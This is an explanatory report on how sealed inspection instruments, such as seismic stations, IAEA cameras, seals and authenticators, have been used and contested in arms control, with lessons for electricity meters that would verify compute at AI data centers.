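# Sealed inspection instruments inside another state's facilities, and what they show about electricity meters at AI data centers

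## Why inspectors place their own instruments in another state's facilities

Sealed inspection instruments are measuring devices that a foreign state or an international body installs inside the facilities of a state it is checking. They include cameras, radiation detectors, flow monitors and seismometers. Each sits in a housing that shows whether anyone has opened it, and some stay in place for years. Nuclear inspectors have used them for decades. Researchers who study possible agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now propose using electricity meters in a similar way at the data centers where companies train and run large AI models.

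Suppose a state joins an agreement restricting the training of certain AI models. It declares a data center, which means it reports the site and the work done there, and opens the site to agreed checks. Chips draw power whenever they compute, so the electricity entering the building roughly limits how much computing anyone can do inside it. But the only record of that electricity comes from a utility that the same state controls. The state appoints the utility's managers, owns the billing meters and keeps the database. An inspector who checks the declaration against the utility's figures is therefore relying on the same state for both.

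International AI agreements would rely heavily on such declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for these agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*, and they expect most existing computing capacity to come under control because states declare it on joining. Half of the proposals include sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, alongside cameras, resident inspectors and other checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how a power meter would help check a declaration. A site's declared uses should add up to the total computing estimated from the sensors. A meter at a declared site gives no evidence about undeclared sites, which inspectors would have to find by other means.

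An inspector who can't trust the utility's records can install a separate meter, but the host still controls nearly everything around it. The host is the state on whose site an instrument stands, or the operator under that state's authority. A meter on a large supply takes its signal from instrument transformers, which scale a high current or voltage down to a level that electronics can read, and these would sit in switchgear that the host maintains. The host also guards the door, runs the network that carries the readings out, and has technicians in the building when no inspector is there. So even if the inspector's meter is perfect, the inspector may not know whether it measures all the site's electricity, or whether the host has replaced it with another device.

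Technical work on metering AI data centers tends not to address how an inspector would get a trusted instrument into another state's facility. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) assumes that the verifier owns the current probe and that the operator cannot touch it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and sovereignty frictions out of their assessment. In arms control, states have had to deal with both control of the instruments and these legal and sovereignty frictions.

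### What each side must know about the instrument

The inspector and the host each have their own reasons to distrust an instrument the inspector places in the host's facility, so each has a process for checking it. The inspector's process is called authentication. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* describes it as gaining confidence that the equipment gives correct and complete data and that nobody has altered it to give a false impression of compliance. Through certification, the host satisfies itself that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and will reveal nothing sensitive beyond what the agreement covers.

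Several offices on the host's side have a say in certification, because different people usually handle facility safety, physical security and information security. At a data center, the electrical engineers would want assurance that a fault in the meter could not trip the power supply. The security staff would worry about fine-grained power readings, which can reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues accept this concern and include strict vetting of such sensors among the safeguards any scheme would need.

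In the older literature, "authentication" has two meanings. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), a paper by experts from the American weapons laboratories, notes that Americans apply the word to equipment, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies it to data and treats the security of equipment as part of vulnerability assessment. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) uses it for both. It helps to distinguish equipment authentication (is this the agreed instrument, working as designed?) from data authentication (did this reading come from that instrument, at that time, unaltered?). An inspector needs both, because data authentication relies on cryptography, and a valid cryptographic mark on a reading from a doctored sensor proves only that the doctored sensor produced it.

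In principle, the host and the inspector want much the same thing, but problems arise over access. Brotz sums up the two processes as ensuring that the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else.

When an inspector installs a meter in a steel box, the host's engineer wants to look inside for a hidden transmitter or for memory that the drawings do not show. The surest way is to open the box alone, with as much time as the job needs. Once the engineer has done so, the inspector no longer knows what is in the box and cannot trust it. If the inspector forbids opening it, the host has an unexplained foreign device on the main supply of a sensitive site, and a prudent host will refuse to switch it on.

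American and Russian negotiators had to decide how a host could check inspectors' equipment. Under rules adopted by the START arms treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the inspecting side gave the host one specimen of each item of radiation-detection equipment, except the calibration source, to examine or buy. A host that buys the specimen can take it apart without touching the inspectors' own set, but it must then trust that the two are alike. The later New START treaty let the host examine the inspectors' own equipment. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days ahead, that the host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present, and that it was kept between uses in a storage facility the host controlled. They call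 certification a prime opportunity for tampering.

The inspectors' own checks under New START were thin by comparison, mainly confirming that the neutron detectors responded to a test source. Tolk (2007) warns in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that such performance tests will not catch a hidden feature that makes an instrument behave well under test and misreport in use. That weakness was probably tolerable under New START because the instrument only had to count neutrons, mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. It would matter more for a meter whose readings fed a running account of a site's electricity.

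In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) attribute the conflict to timing, since each side wants to be the last to have access to the device and only one can be. They propose a jointly designed device with several identical copies, all certified by the host. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and takes another home for any tests it likes, while the spares are stored under both sides' seals. A host that altered some of the copies would risk the inspector taking an altered one home to test.

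The scheme works only while each side keeps track of the copies it cares about. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, concede that it can become cumbersome and expensive and that its practicalities were poorly understood. They also note that the host insists on total confidence, while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence. Two restraints counteract this imbalance. Either party can veto the design, and under most treaties the host will later be the inspector. The second restraint is missing when the inspector is an international agency, which has no plants of its own to open.

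### Seals, enclosures and instruments that run alone

Random selection suits a device that inspectors use only during visits. An electricity meter would have to stay installed, and for nearly all of its life it would be in the host's facility with no inspector present.

Inspectors can leave instruments running in a facility while they are away, which is called unattended monitoring. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines an unattended monitoring system as a tamper-indicating system that operates continuously and takes measurements without an inspector's intervention. The IAEA gives the refuelling of a light-water reactor as a typical use. Refuelling can take weeks, and cameras and radiation detectors record it so that no inspector has to stand by. Inspectors travel less and plants are interrupted less often, but the inspector can't watch the instrument directly. MacArthur and colleagues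 think it is extremely difficult for an inspecting party to keep custody of equipment inside a host's facility, and Kouzes and colleagues say that devices that reveal tampering matter most for unattended equipment.

The most common of these is the seal, which joins the moving parts of a container, such as its lid and body, so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence, though it does not keep anyone out. The IAEA uses both passive and active seals. Passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors identify each one by its number and unique markings. Active seals monitor a loop of optical fibre or similar material and log every opening and closing. With either type, inspectors have to examine the seal, the way it is attached, and the container.

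Inspectors install their own instruments because a seal protects only the opening it is attached to. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) explains that a tamper-indicating enclosure extends this protection to the walls. It is made of materials that are hard to repair unnoticed, such as anodized aluminum, which shows bare metal where something cuts the surface. In industrial settings, ordinary knocks can also leave marks that an inspector must then interpret. Inspectors can have their own cabinets built to any specification but may have little freedom to coat or modify the plant's. A data center would probably have both inspector-owned and host-owned enclosures, with the meter in the inspector's box and the instrument transformers in the host's switchgear.

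Seals and enclosures protect continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets an inspector rely on earlier measurements without repeating them. An inspector who has counted the fuel in a store and sealed the door can come back a year later, find the seal intact and skip the count. A broken seal does not by itself show that material is missing, and under the IAEA's rule, measuring the nuclear material again provides the final answer. Past electricity use cannot be measured again, because the energy has left the building as heat. An inspector who loses confidence in a month of meter readings can narrow the gap in the record only with other evidence.

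### The IAEA and the INF Treaty

Most of the practical experience comes from two settings. The IAEA checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, known as safeguards. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. During 2024, IAEA staff carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

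The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987 to abolish their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They eliminated 2,692 of these missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). The treaty also let each side continuously monitor the exits of one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years, an arrangement called portal monitoring. The treaty lapsed in August 2019, after the American withdrawal described in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

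### Five questions to ask of every case

A reactor camera and a scanner at a missile plant's gate have little in common as machines, but the arrangements around them can be compared by asking the same five questions about each.

1. Who built the instrument? In most IAEA inspections the inspector designs and builds the system and the host then certifies it. Some systems for measuring warhead material reverse the order, and MacArthur and colleagues observe that the inspector's chance to authenticate those is often very constrained. The maker's label can mislead. Brotz counts equipment as provided by whichever party last had sole control of it, so a commercial meter that the host bought and kept ready for the inspector is a host's meter.

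2. Who could open it? The answer covers keys and seals, and also who had to be in the room. Repairs belong here as well, since Kouzes and colleagues advise authenticating a system afresh after any repair or upgrade.

3. Who saw the data? Readings may go to the inspector alone, or to both parties at once, or to the host first. Some instruments are joint-use equipment, whose readings serve both the inspector and the operator or host authority. The IAEA requires written procedures for these, to keep its own conclusions independent.

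4. What did the instrument depend on the host for? Power and a data line are the plain cases, and the IAEA fits its newer cameras with long-lasting batteries for periods without outside supply. Permission is a dependence too. As *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) sets out, the agency may install its own surveillance equipment or apply its own seals only if the parties have agreed to this and specified it in subsidiary arrangements.

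5. What happened in a dispute? Seals break by accident, and hosts and inspectors can read the same mark on a housing differently. The INF Treaty had a standing body for such quarrels, the Special Verification Commission, which also decided the characteristics of inspection equipment and how inspectors could use it. Design papers give little help with a host that has stopped wanting the agreement to work. MacArthur and colleagues exclude that possibility from the start, so the evidence on it has to come from cases in which a host did turn against the instruments on its soil.

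## Seismic stations designed to run unattended on Soviet soil

In the late 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built a prototype seismic station that could run on Soviet territory for about a year without staff. The United States was negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests with the Soviet Union and Britain, and wanted instruments inside the Soviet Union to check that testing had stopped. The engineers faced much the same problem as the designer of an inspector's electricity meter at an AI data center.

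### Why the talks called for stations inside the Soviet Union

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground testing legal. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does, and stations thousands of kilometers away can record a large one. Small explosions are harder to monitor because their signals can disappear in the Earth's natural noise, and a state can muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the U.S. Congress, adds that the smaller the explosion, the more earthquakes and industrial blasts inspectors have to distinguish it from. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Technology* (1989), monitoring a comprehensive ban requires stations 100 to 1,000 kilometers apart. In a country as large as the Soviet Union, some of those stations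 have to be inside its borders.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that in 1963 an American negotiator read Soviet diplomats a set of suggestions for automatic seismic stations in the United States. *CTB Negotiations*, a confidential British government draft written after mid-December 1978, reports that on 27 June of that year the United States proposed 15 stations at named Soviet locations, all to be in place within two years of the treaty taking effect. Under the proposal, at least two would later become arrays of about 25 instruments. The Soviet side wanted to start with its own existing stations and equipment and leave continuous, authenticated data to a second stage.

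By October the Americans had cut their request to ten stations for a three-year treaty. In November the Soviet negotiators said that such a short treaty needed none, but that they would accept ten if the United States and Britain each took ten. They would not discuss how well the stations would perform or when they would be installed. Reciprocity usually restrains the inspector, but here it also let the Soviet Union demand more in return for stations it did not want. British officials saw no convincing technical reason for stations on British territory, and the State Department's history of the period lists British opposition to them among the factors that affected the talks.

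### The National Seismic Station

Sandia called its design the National Seismic Station and had it working in less than 18 months. The British draft lists the main parts: a seismometer pressed against firm rock in a deep, narrow borehole, equipment to record or continuously transmit its signals, and devices to guard against tampering. Advances in satellite communications made the station possible in 1978, according to *Sandia's FACT Site*, Sandia National Laboratories' history of its seismic test ground. A satellite link also avoided the need to send readings over Soviet telephone lines.

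The station had its own power supply. A typical installation had two 2,000-liter propane tanks feeding generators that turn heat directly into electricity, which kept the 150-watt system running for about a year. The station would have kept running if the host's grid failed or the host switched it off. But a crew still had to bring fuel, so the inspector depended on the host to allow a yearly visit. Sandia expected newer systems, especially arrays, to need more power, and therefore more tanks or more frequent refueling. Propane was also not available everywhere, so the laboratory was studying jet fuel, kerosene and radioisotope generators. A data center meter raises a different power problem, because its most convenient power source is the supply it measures.

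Sandia almost certainly never installed one of these stations in the Soviet Union. Its magazine says the laboratory "fielded" the station, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks shows that in the spring of 1980 even the loan of a prototype was only an offer. American officials were then examining the prototype for parts that might give away advanced technology. They planned to consider replacing those parts with less advanced ones, even though this would reduce performance, and then to decide whether to withdraw the offer. An inspecting government may therefore withhold a good instrument to protect its own technology.

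The three governments suspended the talks in 1980. Ringdal (1987) notes that they had by then agreed on several verification measures, including the exchange of data from high-quality stations inside their countries. Sandia deployed a Regional Seismic Test Network in 1981 and 1982, partly to find out how the equipment held up over long periods, and its accounts mention no Soviet site. A team from three American universities did establish a station near the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986, but under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, outside any treaty (Berger, Brune and colleagues, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). The National Seismic Station is therefore good evidence of what engineers thought a distrustful host and inspector would need, but not of how a host would have treated it.

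### How the station authenticated its data

Sandia's magazine describes the station's method of data authentication, which worked roughly as follows.

1. The station divided the seismic data into blocks, each covering one second.

2. An electronic unit called the authenticator held a secret key. From the key and the block of data it computed a short check word. A change in the data would call for a different check word, and nobody could compute the right one without the key.

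3. The station sent the block and its check word together.

4. The inspector, who held the same key, repeated the computation on the data received. If the two check words agreed, the inspector accepted the block.

Because the blocks are short, one bad check word casts doubt on only a second of data rather than the whole day's recording. The authenticator also changed its key automatically from time to time and stored enough keys for several years, so the inspector did not have to visit just to replace them. A copy of an old recording would fail the check once the key had changed.

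This depends on keeping the keys secret in a place the host controls. Sandia put the authenticator down the borehole, close to the seismometers, with a radiation shield around it to stop anyone from probing for the keys. If someone tried to raise the assembly, the authenticator destroyed the keys. The host could still disable the station by digging it up, but it would not get the keys it needed to forge data that passed the check.

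*Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020) describes a related design in which the sensors sit in a steel tube and concrete fills the hole around it. The assembly is so solid that the seismometers will probably register any attempt to get at them, and random inspections add a further check. An electricity meter can't detect tampering in this way, because a technician can open a switchgear cabinet without affecting the current the meter measures.

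### Readable data and disputed data

Sandia left the data unencrypted, so the host could read everything the station sent as soon as it was sent and check that the station was collecting and transmitting only seismic measurements. Encryption would have protected the readings just as well against forgery, but the host would have had a foreign transmitter on its soil sending messages it couldn't read.

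Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's work on cryptography, studied this arrangement under the name "authentication without secrecy". *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) gives an example that uses encryption but lets the host decrypt the messages. The sender takes a 48-bit reading, adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits. The receiver decrypts the message and accepts it only if the 16 zeros are there. A forger without the encryption key can only guess, and 2<sup>48</sup> of the 2<sup>64</sup> possible encrypted messages will pass, so each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being accepted.

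If a single key both encrypts and decrypts messages, a host that has it in advance can forge them. The host must therefore wait for the key until after each exchange, and meanwhile trust that the message contained nothing improper. With separate keys for encryption and decryption, the host can hold the decryption key from the start and read each message before passing it on, but it cannot use that key to forge messages.

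Another weakness of a shared key is that the check word can convince only the inspector that the data are genuine. Suppose the inspector announces that a station recorded a nuclear explosion, and produces the seismic data with a valid check word. The host replies that the inspector made up the data. The inspector could have done so, since it holds the same key as the station, and a third government has no way to tell from the evidence who is lying.

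Digital signatures deal with this by separating signing from checking. The instrument signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. The inspector can then show the signed reading to a third party without being open to a charge of forgery. Anderson points out that a party could still disown a signed message by claiming that the official in charge of the keys had defected and someone had forged the signature. The designers therefore had the package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official on either side ever had the private key.

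Simmons went further in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), proposing to chain together authentication systems contributed by the different parties so that each had to trust only its own. Forging data undetected would require all the parties to collude, no single party could undermine the others' confidence in the data, and no part of the data had to be kept secret from anyone. He concluded that nearly two decades of work had produced a complete technical solution. This conclusion applies only if a sound measuring system exists and any cheating consists of manipulating its data, both of which he assumed.

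Public keys are even more useful when many states are inspecting, because every one of them would need a copy of a shared key and could then use it to forge data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia paper, recommended public-key authentication for treaties with many members and advised authenticating data at all critical stations. Sandia also built authentication into a video surveillance system for the IAEA.

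### What an authenticator might hide

Even when the host can read the measurements, it still has reason to worry about the check word or signature next to them. To the host, this looks like a string of random digits, and it can't tell whether the string also carries a message.

Simmons found that an instrument could hide information in its authenticators. If two different authenticators are both valid for the same reading, the instrument can choose which to send, and a receiver who knows the arrangement learns something from the choice. The host sees only an accurate reading and a valid authenticator. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting it could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

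In the systems he first studied, hidden information came at a price, since every hidden bit removed a bit of protection against forgery. Digital signatures made matters worse for the host. Simmons showed that two newly proposed signature schemes had enough spare room for a hidden message as long as the open one, with no loss of protection. The technique that best settles disputes between the parties was thus also a good place to hide information. (J. M. Pollard broke one of the two schemes within a week of Simmons's presentation, a risk that also hangs over any scheme sealed into a borehole for years.)

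Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, traces his discovery of these channels to a 1978 American proposal in which the United States would have been the host. The Soviet Union was to verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In Anderson's version, 100 missiles would move among the silos, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would report only whether a missile was there. Ten extra bits, hidden in the report, would be enough to identify any one of the silos, and the Soviet Union could then have aimed at the 100 that held missiles.

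Parts of this story are doubtful. Klaus Schmeh, writing on ScienceBlogs in 2018, noted that Simmons wrote his account some 20 years after the events and used illustrations based on notes he no longer fully understood. One of Schmeh's readers disputed the treaty background, arguing that the SALT II arms agreement did not require cuts to Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile. Schmeh also reports that the National Security Agency accepted the method in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. None of this affects the mathematics, which Simmons had published in the 1980s, because it does not depend on what anyone planned to do with the missiles.

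Anderson's remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one possible signature for each message. The designers of the seismic packages also considered having one side build several devices and letting the other take some apart, much like the random selection that MacArthur and colleagues later proposed for warhead measurements. The host of an electricity meter would have good reason to insist on such precautions, because a meter that reports only a daily total may take far more detailed readings internally. A data center's security staff would least want those readings to get out.

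### Stations run by their hosts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, relies on a worldwide network called the International Monitoring System. *Seismology and CTBT Verification* (Richards, 2000) describes the plan for its seismic stations, in which 50 primary stations send data continuously by satellite to a center in Vienna and 120 auxiliary stations send data on request. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles. Host countries operate the stations, according to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times. This avoids many of the arguments over foreign equipment that slowed the talks of the 1970s, but it leaves the host's staff in charge of the instrument and its connection to Vienna.

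On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test at Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear engineers. Outside experts suspected that the accident involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days later the CTBTO, the treaty's organization in Vienna, said that four of its stations had detected an event coinciding with the explosion (The Moscow Times, 2019).

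Russia then had seven of the network's radioactive-particle detectors on its territory, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019). The two nearest the explosion, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data within days, and the stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo soon did the same. According to the University of Vienna (2019), Lassina Zerbo, the CTBTO's head, first made the outages public on Twitter on 18 August. Zerbo said his organization was working with the station operators to address technical problems, and Russia attributed the outages to communication and network problems. On 20 August the Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about (Reuters, *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline*, 2019).

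Many analysts suspected that Russia had cut off the data on purpose. A guest post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), called the Russian explanation vague and considered whether the detectors could have failed together by chance. If, for example, each of the seven detectors were out of action one day in twenty, for unrelated reasons, four or more would be silent on the same day only about once in 5,000 days. But this calculation doesn't hold if the stations shared a communications link, because one ordinary fault could then have silenced them all, and an outsider could not tell that from a deliberate order. The timing still makes an innocent fault hard to believe, though it doesn't prove intent.

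Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center, a nonproliferation research institute, told the German broadcaster DW that the stations had probably kept recording and that Russia had not passed on the results. Authentication would expose a host that altered the readings, but it can't stop a host from withholding them and blaming the network. Losing a seismic station may not matter much, because the waves cross borders and Richards counts hundreds of other institutions that run seismometers. Far fewer outside instruments could make up for the loss of an electricity meter.

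At least one of the four stations was transmitting again by 20 August, according to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). If an instrument signs its readings as it makes them and stores them safely, an inspector can still check them when they arrive late, so the host gains some time but cannot use it to rewrite the readings.

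## The IAEA's unattended monitoring systems

The IAEA mostly brings its own instruments, whereas the test-ban organization relies on stations that host countries run. The IAEA leaves its instruments in nuclear plants for months at a time and collects many of the readings from its own offices. One of them calculates a research reactor's power from the heat the reactor gives off, and is probably the existing instrument most similar to an inspector's electricity meter at a data center.

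### How many instruments the agency runs

The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to a video that opened its November 2026 safeguards symposium (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). In 2024, it had 1,359 cameras working or ready for use at 231 facilities, and it remotely collected 1,927 data streams from unattended instruments at 167 facilities in 32 states. The IAEA also has about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors in place.

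The table adds earlier counts from the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the *Nuclear Verification* chapter of its annual report for 2022, and the IAEA summary for 2023. A dash means these publications give no figure.

| Year | Cameras | Seals verified | Remote data streams | Facilities sending data remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,133 | about 28,200 | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,414 | nearly 30,000 | 1,782 | 159 |
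| 2023 | 1,376 | 26,000 | – | 165 |
| 2024 | 1,359 | – | 1,927 | 167 |
| 2025 | nearly 1,400 | more than 24,000 | – | – |

Remote data streams grew by about 8 percent between 2022 and 2024, while the number of cameras fell slightly. In 2024 the agency had 1,388 facilities and other locations under safeguards. About one in six had a camera and one in eight sent data remotely, so most had neither. Many of those sites hold too little nuclear material to justify permanent equipment.

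### What the host has agreed to

A state consents to IAEA instruments in stages. It first concludes a safeguards agreement, which for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons follows INFCIRC/153, a model from the early 1970s. The model gives inspectors the right to make independent measurements, check that the plant's own instruments work properly, and use their own equipment. The state and the IAEA then negotiate subsidiary arrangements, which cover any equipment or seals that inspectors leave behind.

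The host state must also help inspectors obtain any services they need that are readily available in the country. If the containment around nuclear material changes unexpectedly, so that someone could have removed material, the state must report this without delay. A host that accidentally damages a sealed store may therefore have to tell the IAEA before any inspector finds the damage. The detailed arrangements for each facility can cover practical matters such as power and lighting for a camera.

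The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997, requires states that have brought it into force to permit and protect the transmission of readings from the agency's unattended instruments to its offices. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 144 states with the protocol in force and 47 with only a safeguards agreement. In those 47, the agency has to negotiate remote transmission without being able to rely on that obligation.

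In return, the IAEA must avoid hampering the plant's operation and must protect commercial secrets. The designers of a metering agreement might want to copy one of the agency's legal powers. Its Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency can't verify that no material has gone to weapons, even without proof that any has. A host therefore can't escape consequences simply by leaving inspectors with too little evidence, though the Board still has to decide to act.

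### From a sensor to an inspector's conclusion

Before the IAEA installs a new type of instrument, people who didn't develop it check it for weaknesses. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, describes the process as it stood in 2017. Member states develop much of the equipment through support programs, and a program other than the developer's reviews it for vulnerabilities. Prototypes also undergo trials in working plants, where operators can raise concerns. Authorization can take several years, so the security features may be dated by the time the equipment is approved.

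Suppose the instruments are then installed at a store for spent reactor fuel. The operator declares that it brought in one cask on a Tuesday and moved nothing else that month. A camera overlooks the entrance, and a detector beside the route registers neutrons and gamma rays. The camera records movement but not radiation, so its pictures alone would not distinguish a full cask from an empty one. It takes still pictures instead of filming continuously, which the IAEA says saves battery power and makes the images easier to analyze.

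The electronics sit in a tamper-indicating cabinet. The IAEA seals its own equipment as well as nuclear material and important plant machinery, so an inspector who checks the seal on the door of a nuclear material store will also check the seal on the camera's housing.

The system then authenticates the data with the kind of cryptographic check described for the seismic stations. The agency relies on this check because it assumes that readings will cross unsecured lines, both between parts of a system inside the plant and on the way to headquarters.

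The IAEA also encrypts data, unlike Sandia at its seismic stations. In a nuclear plant, the host may worry more about outsiders than about the inspector, since pictures and measurements can reveal how the plant works. Encryption protects the host from eavesdroppers, but unless the host has its own access to the data, it must trust the IAEA about what the transmission contains.

Cameras and other instruments store some of the data on site until the IAEA collects it. Backup batteries can keep the instruments working when the plant's power fails.

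Inspectors can collect the stored data when they visit an unattended system, which Haddal and colleagues say typically happens every 90 days. IAEA headquarters also tests these systems for 90 days, and they must run without failure before they go into the field. A detector could still break down the day after a visit and leave a gap of nearly three months in the data before anyone notices.

Remote transmission can shorten that gap considerably. It also saves inspectors from having to collect data at the plant, and lets staff at headquarters see when an instrument's performance is deteriorating and arrange a repair. Headquarters now requests data directly from cameras, radiation sensors and on-site computers where it can. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the agency approved routine remote transmission at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

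Whitlock (2024) notes that planning for safeguards during a plant's design makes unattended systems and remote transmission easier to use and reduces the need to retrofit equipment. The same is likely true of data centers, where adding a meter to a live high-voltage supply would probably mean shutting down part of that supply.

Once the data reach an inspector, software picks out the images that contain movement. The IAEA has also authorized deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada, which has substantially reduced inspectors' review time. For the planned spent-fuel repository in Finland, it is developing a system that processes data in nearly real time.

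The inspector compares what remains with the operator's declaration. If the pictures show one cask arriving on the Tuesday, the detector registered the expected radiation as it passed, and neither instrument recorded another movement that month, then the data support the declaration. A second burst of radiation on the Friday would need an explanation. The operator may have forgotten to declare a legitimate movement, and the plant's records may settle the question.

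The IAEA then combines the result for one store with laboratory samples, satellite images and trade information to assess the whole state. For 2024 it drew conclusions about 175 states. For 75 of them it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, and for 92 it could say this only of declared material. A camera in a declared store can provide a good deal of evidence for the narrower conclusion, but very little evidence that there is no undeclared material elsewhere, which the broader conclusion also requires.

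### Broken seals and gaps in the record

When a seal is broken or data is missing, inspectors first need to know whether the nuclear material is still there. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the first goal of a return to Iran was to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

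The inspectors' next step depends on what other evidence survives. If a camera failed but the seals on the containers are intact, they may be able to rely on the seals. If both have failed, they may have to measure the material again. Remeasuring can be straightforward for fresh fuel, but it is much harder for spent fuel in a heavy storage cask, which the operator may be unable to open without special equipment. This is a strong reason to put two independent systems on such casks from the start.

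The IAEA (2026) also aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium, which is usable in weapons, within one month. If a gap in monitoring lasts longer than that, the agency may have missed its goal, even if all the uranium is later accounted for.

If the host refuses access, the IAEA cannot determine whether material was diverted, but it can say so without claiming that any is missing. In January 2026, it told Iran that it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted without declarations about the affected facilities and access to verify them (IAEA, 2026).

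It is difficult to say how often broken seals and gaps are innocent, because the IAEA's yearly figures include the number of seals it verified but not how many were broken or why. Its reliability figures give some indication. Between July 2024 and June 2025, its digital cameras, measurement systems, unattended monitors and electronic seals had an availability above 99.9 percent, which the agency defines as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses. The agency attributes this to duplicate and modular equipment and to preventive maintenance.

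The measure counts failures per use, so it does not give the hours of data lost. It implies fewer than one failure in a thousand uses, but a "use" might be a year of operation or a single inspection. It is also unclear from the definition how the agency classes an instrument that stops because the host cut its power.

Still, most gaps could be innocent even with equipment this good. If the IAEA ran 2,000 systems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing innocently in a given year, it would expect two such failures a year. If hosts also deliberately disabled one system every ten years, about 20 of every 21 gaps would be innocent. These numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest why an inspectorate should have a routine way to investigate a gap before it accuses anyone. They also assume an ordinary host, and a gap that begins just as a host has something to hide deserves more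 suspicion.

### How reliable the seals are

Independent tests give reason for caution about seals. In the 1990s Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 94 types of seal, some commercial and some developed by the U.S. government, and found ways to defeat all of them. They also thought small, cheap changes to the seals, or to how people used them, would dramatically improve many of them.

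Seals may still have value in the field despite a failure rate of 100 percent in the laboratory. The Los Alamos team could study each seal at leisure, while someone inside a nuclear plant may have to work in front of a camera, without knowing when an inspector will arrive or which features the inspector will examine. But the study is a good reason not to base an important conclusion on a seal alone.

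The IAEA is gradually replacing its older seals. Its traditional passive seal, in use since the 1960s, is made of copper and brass. To check one, inspectors have to cut the wire, remove the seal and send it to headquarters. In 2009 the agency removed and verified 19,662 seals and checked another 8,532 in place. For about 70 percent of these seals, the inspector had probably left the plant before anyone knew whether the seal was sound.

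In 2022 the agency began to introduce a passive seal made of aluminum and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into the surfaces of its parts. It needs no batteries or maintenance. Development took 12 months, and staff tested thousands of variations, some to destruction. Inspectors can verify the seal on the spot, so they have to send fewer seals back to headquarters. The main benefit is probably that an inspector who finds a problem while still in the building can question the operator and measure the material that day.

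The agency has also started to replace its older electronic seal, and by mid-2025 the new one was in use at eight facilities in four states. In some storage areas, a laser curtain serves part of the purpose of individual seals by detecting anything that enters a defined area. The IAEA had these curtains at five facilities by the end of 2024. It has not published failure rates that would let readers compare the old and new equipment.

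### Why seals and cameras are not enough

Each of the IAEA's methods leaves something unchecked. A seal can show that someone opened a container, but not who did it or what they took. A camera may show who came in if the lights were on and nothing blocked the view. Seals and cameras mainly help confirm that material has stayed in place or followed its expected route. They support the agency's basic method of counting and measuring the material and comparing the result with the state's accounts.

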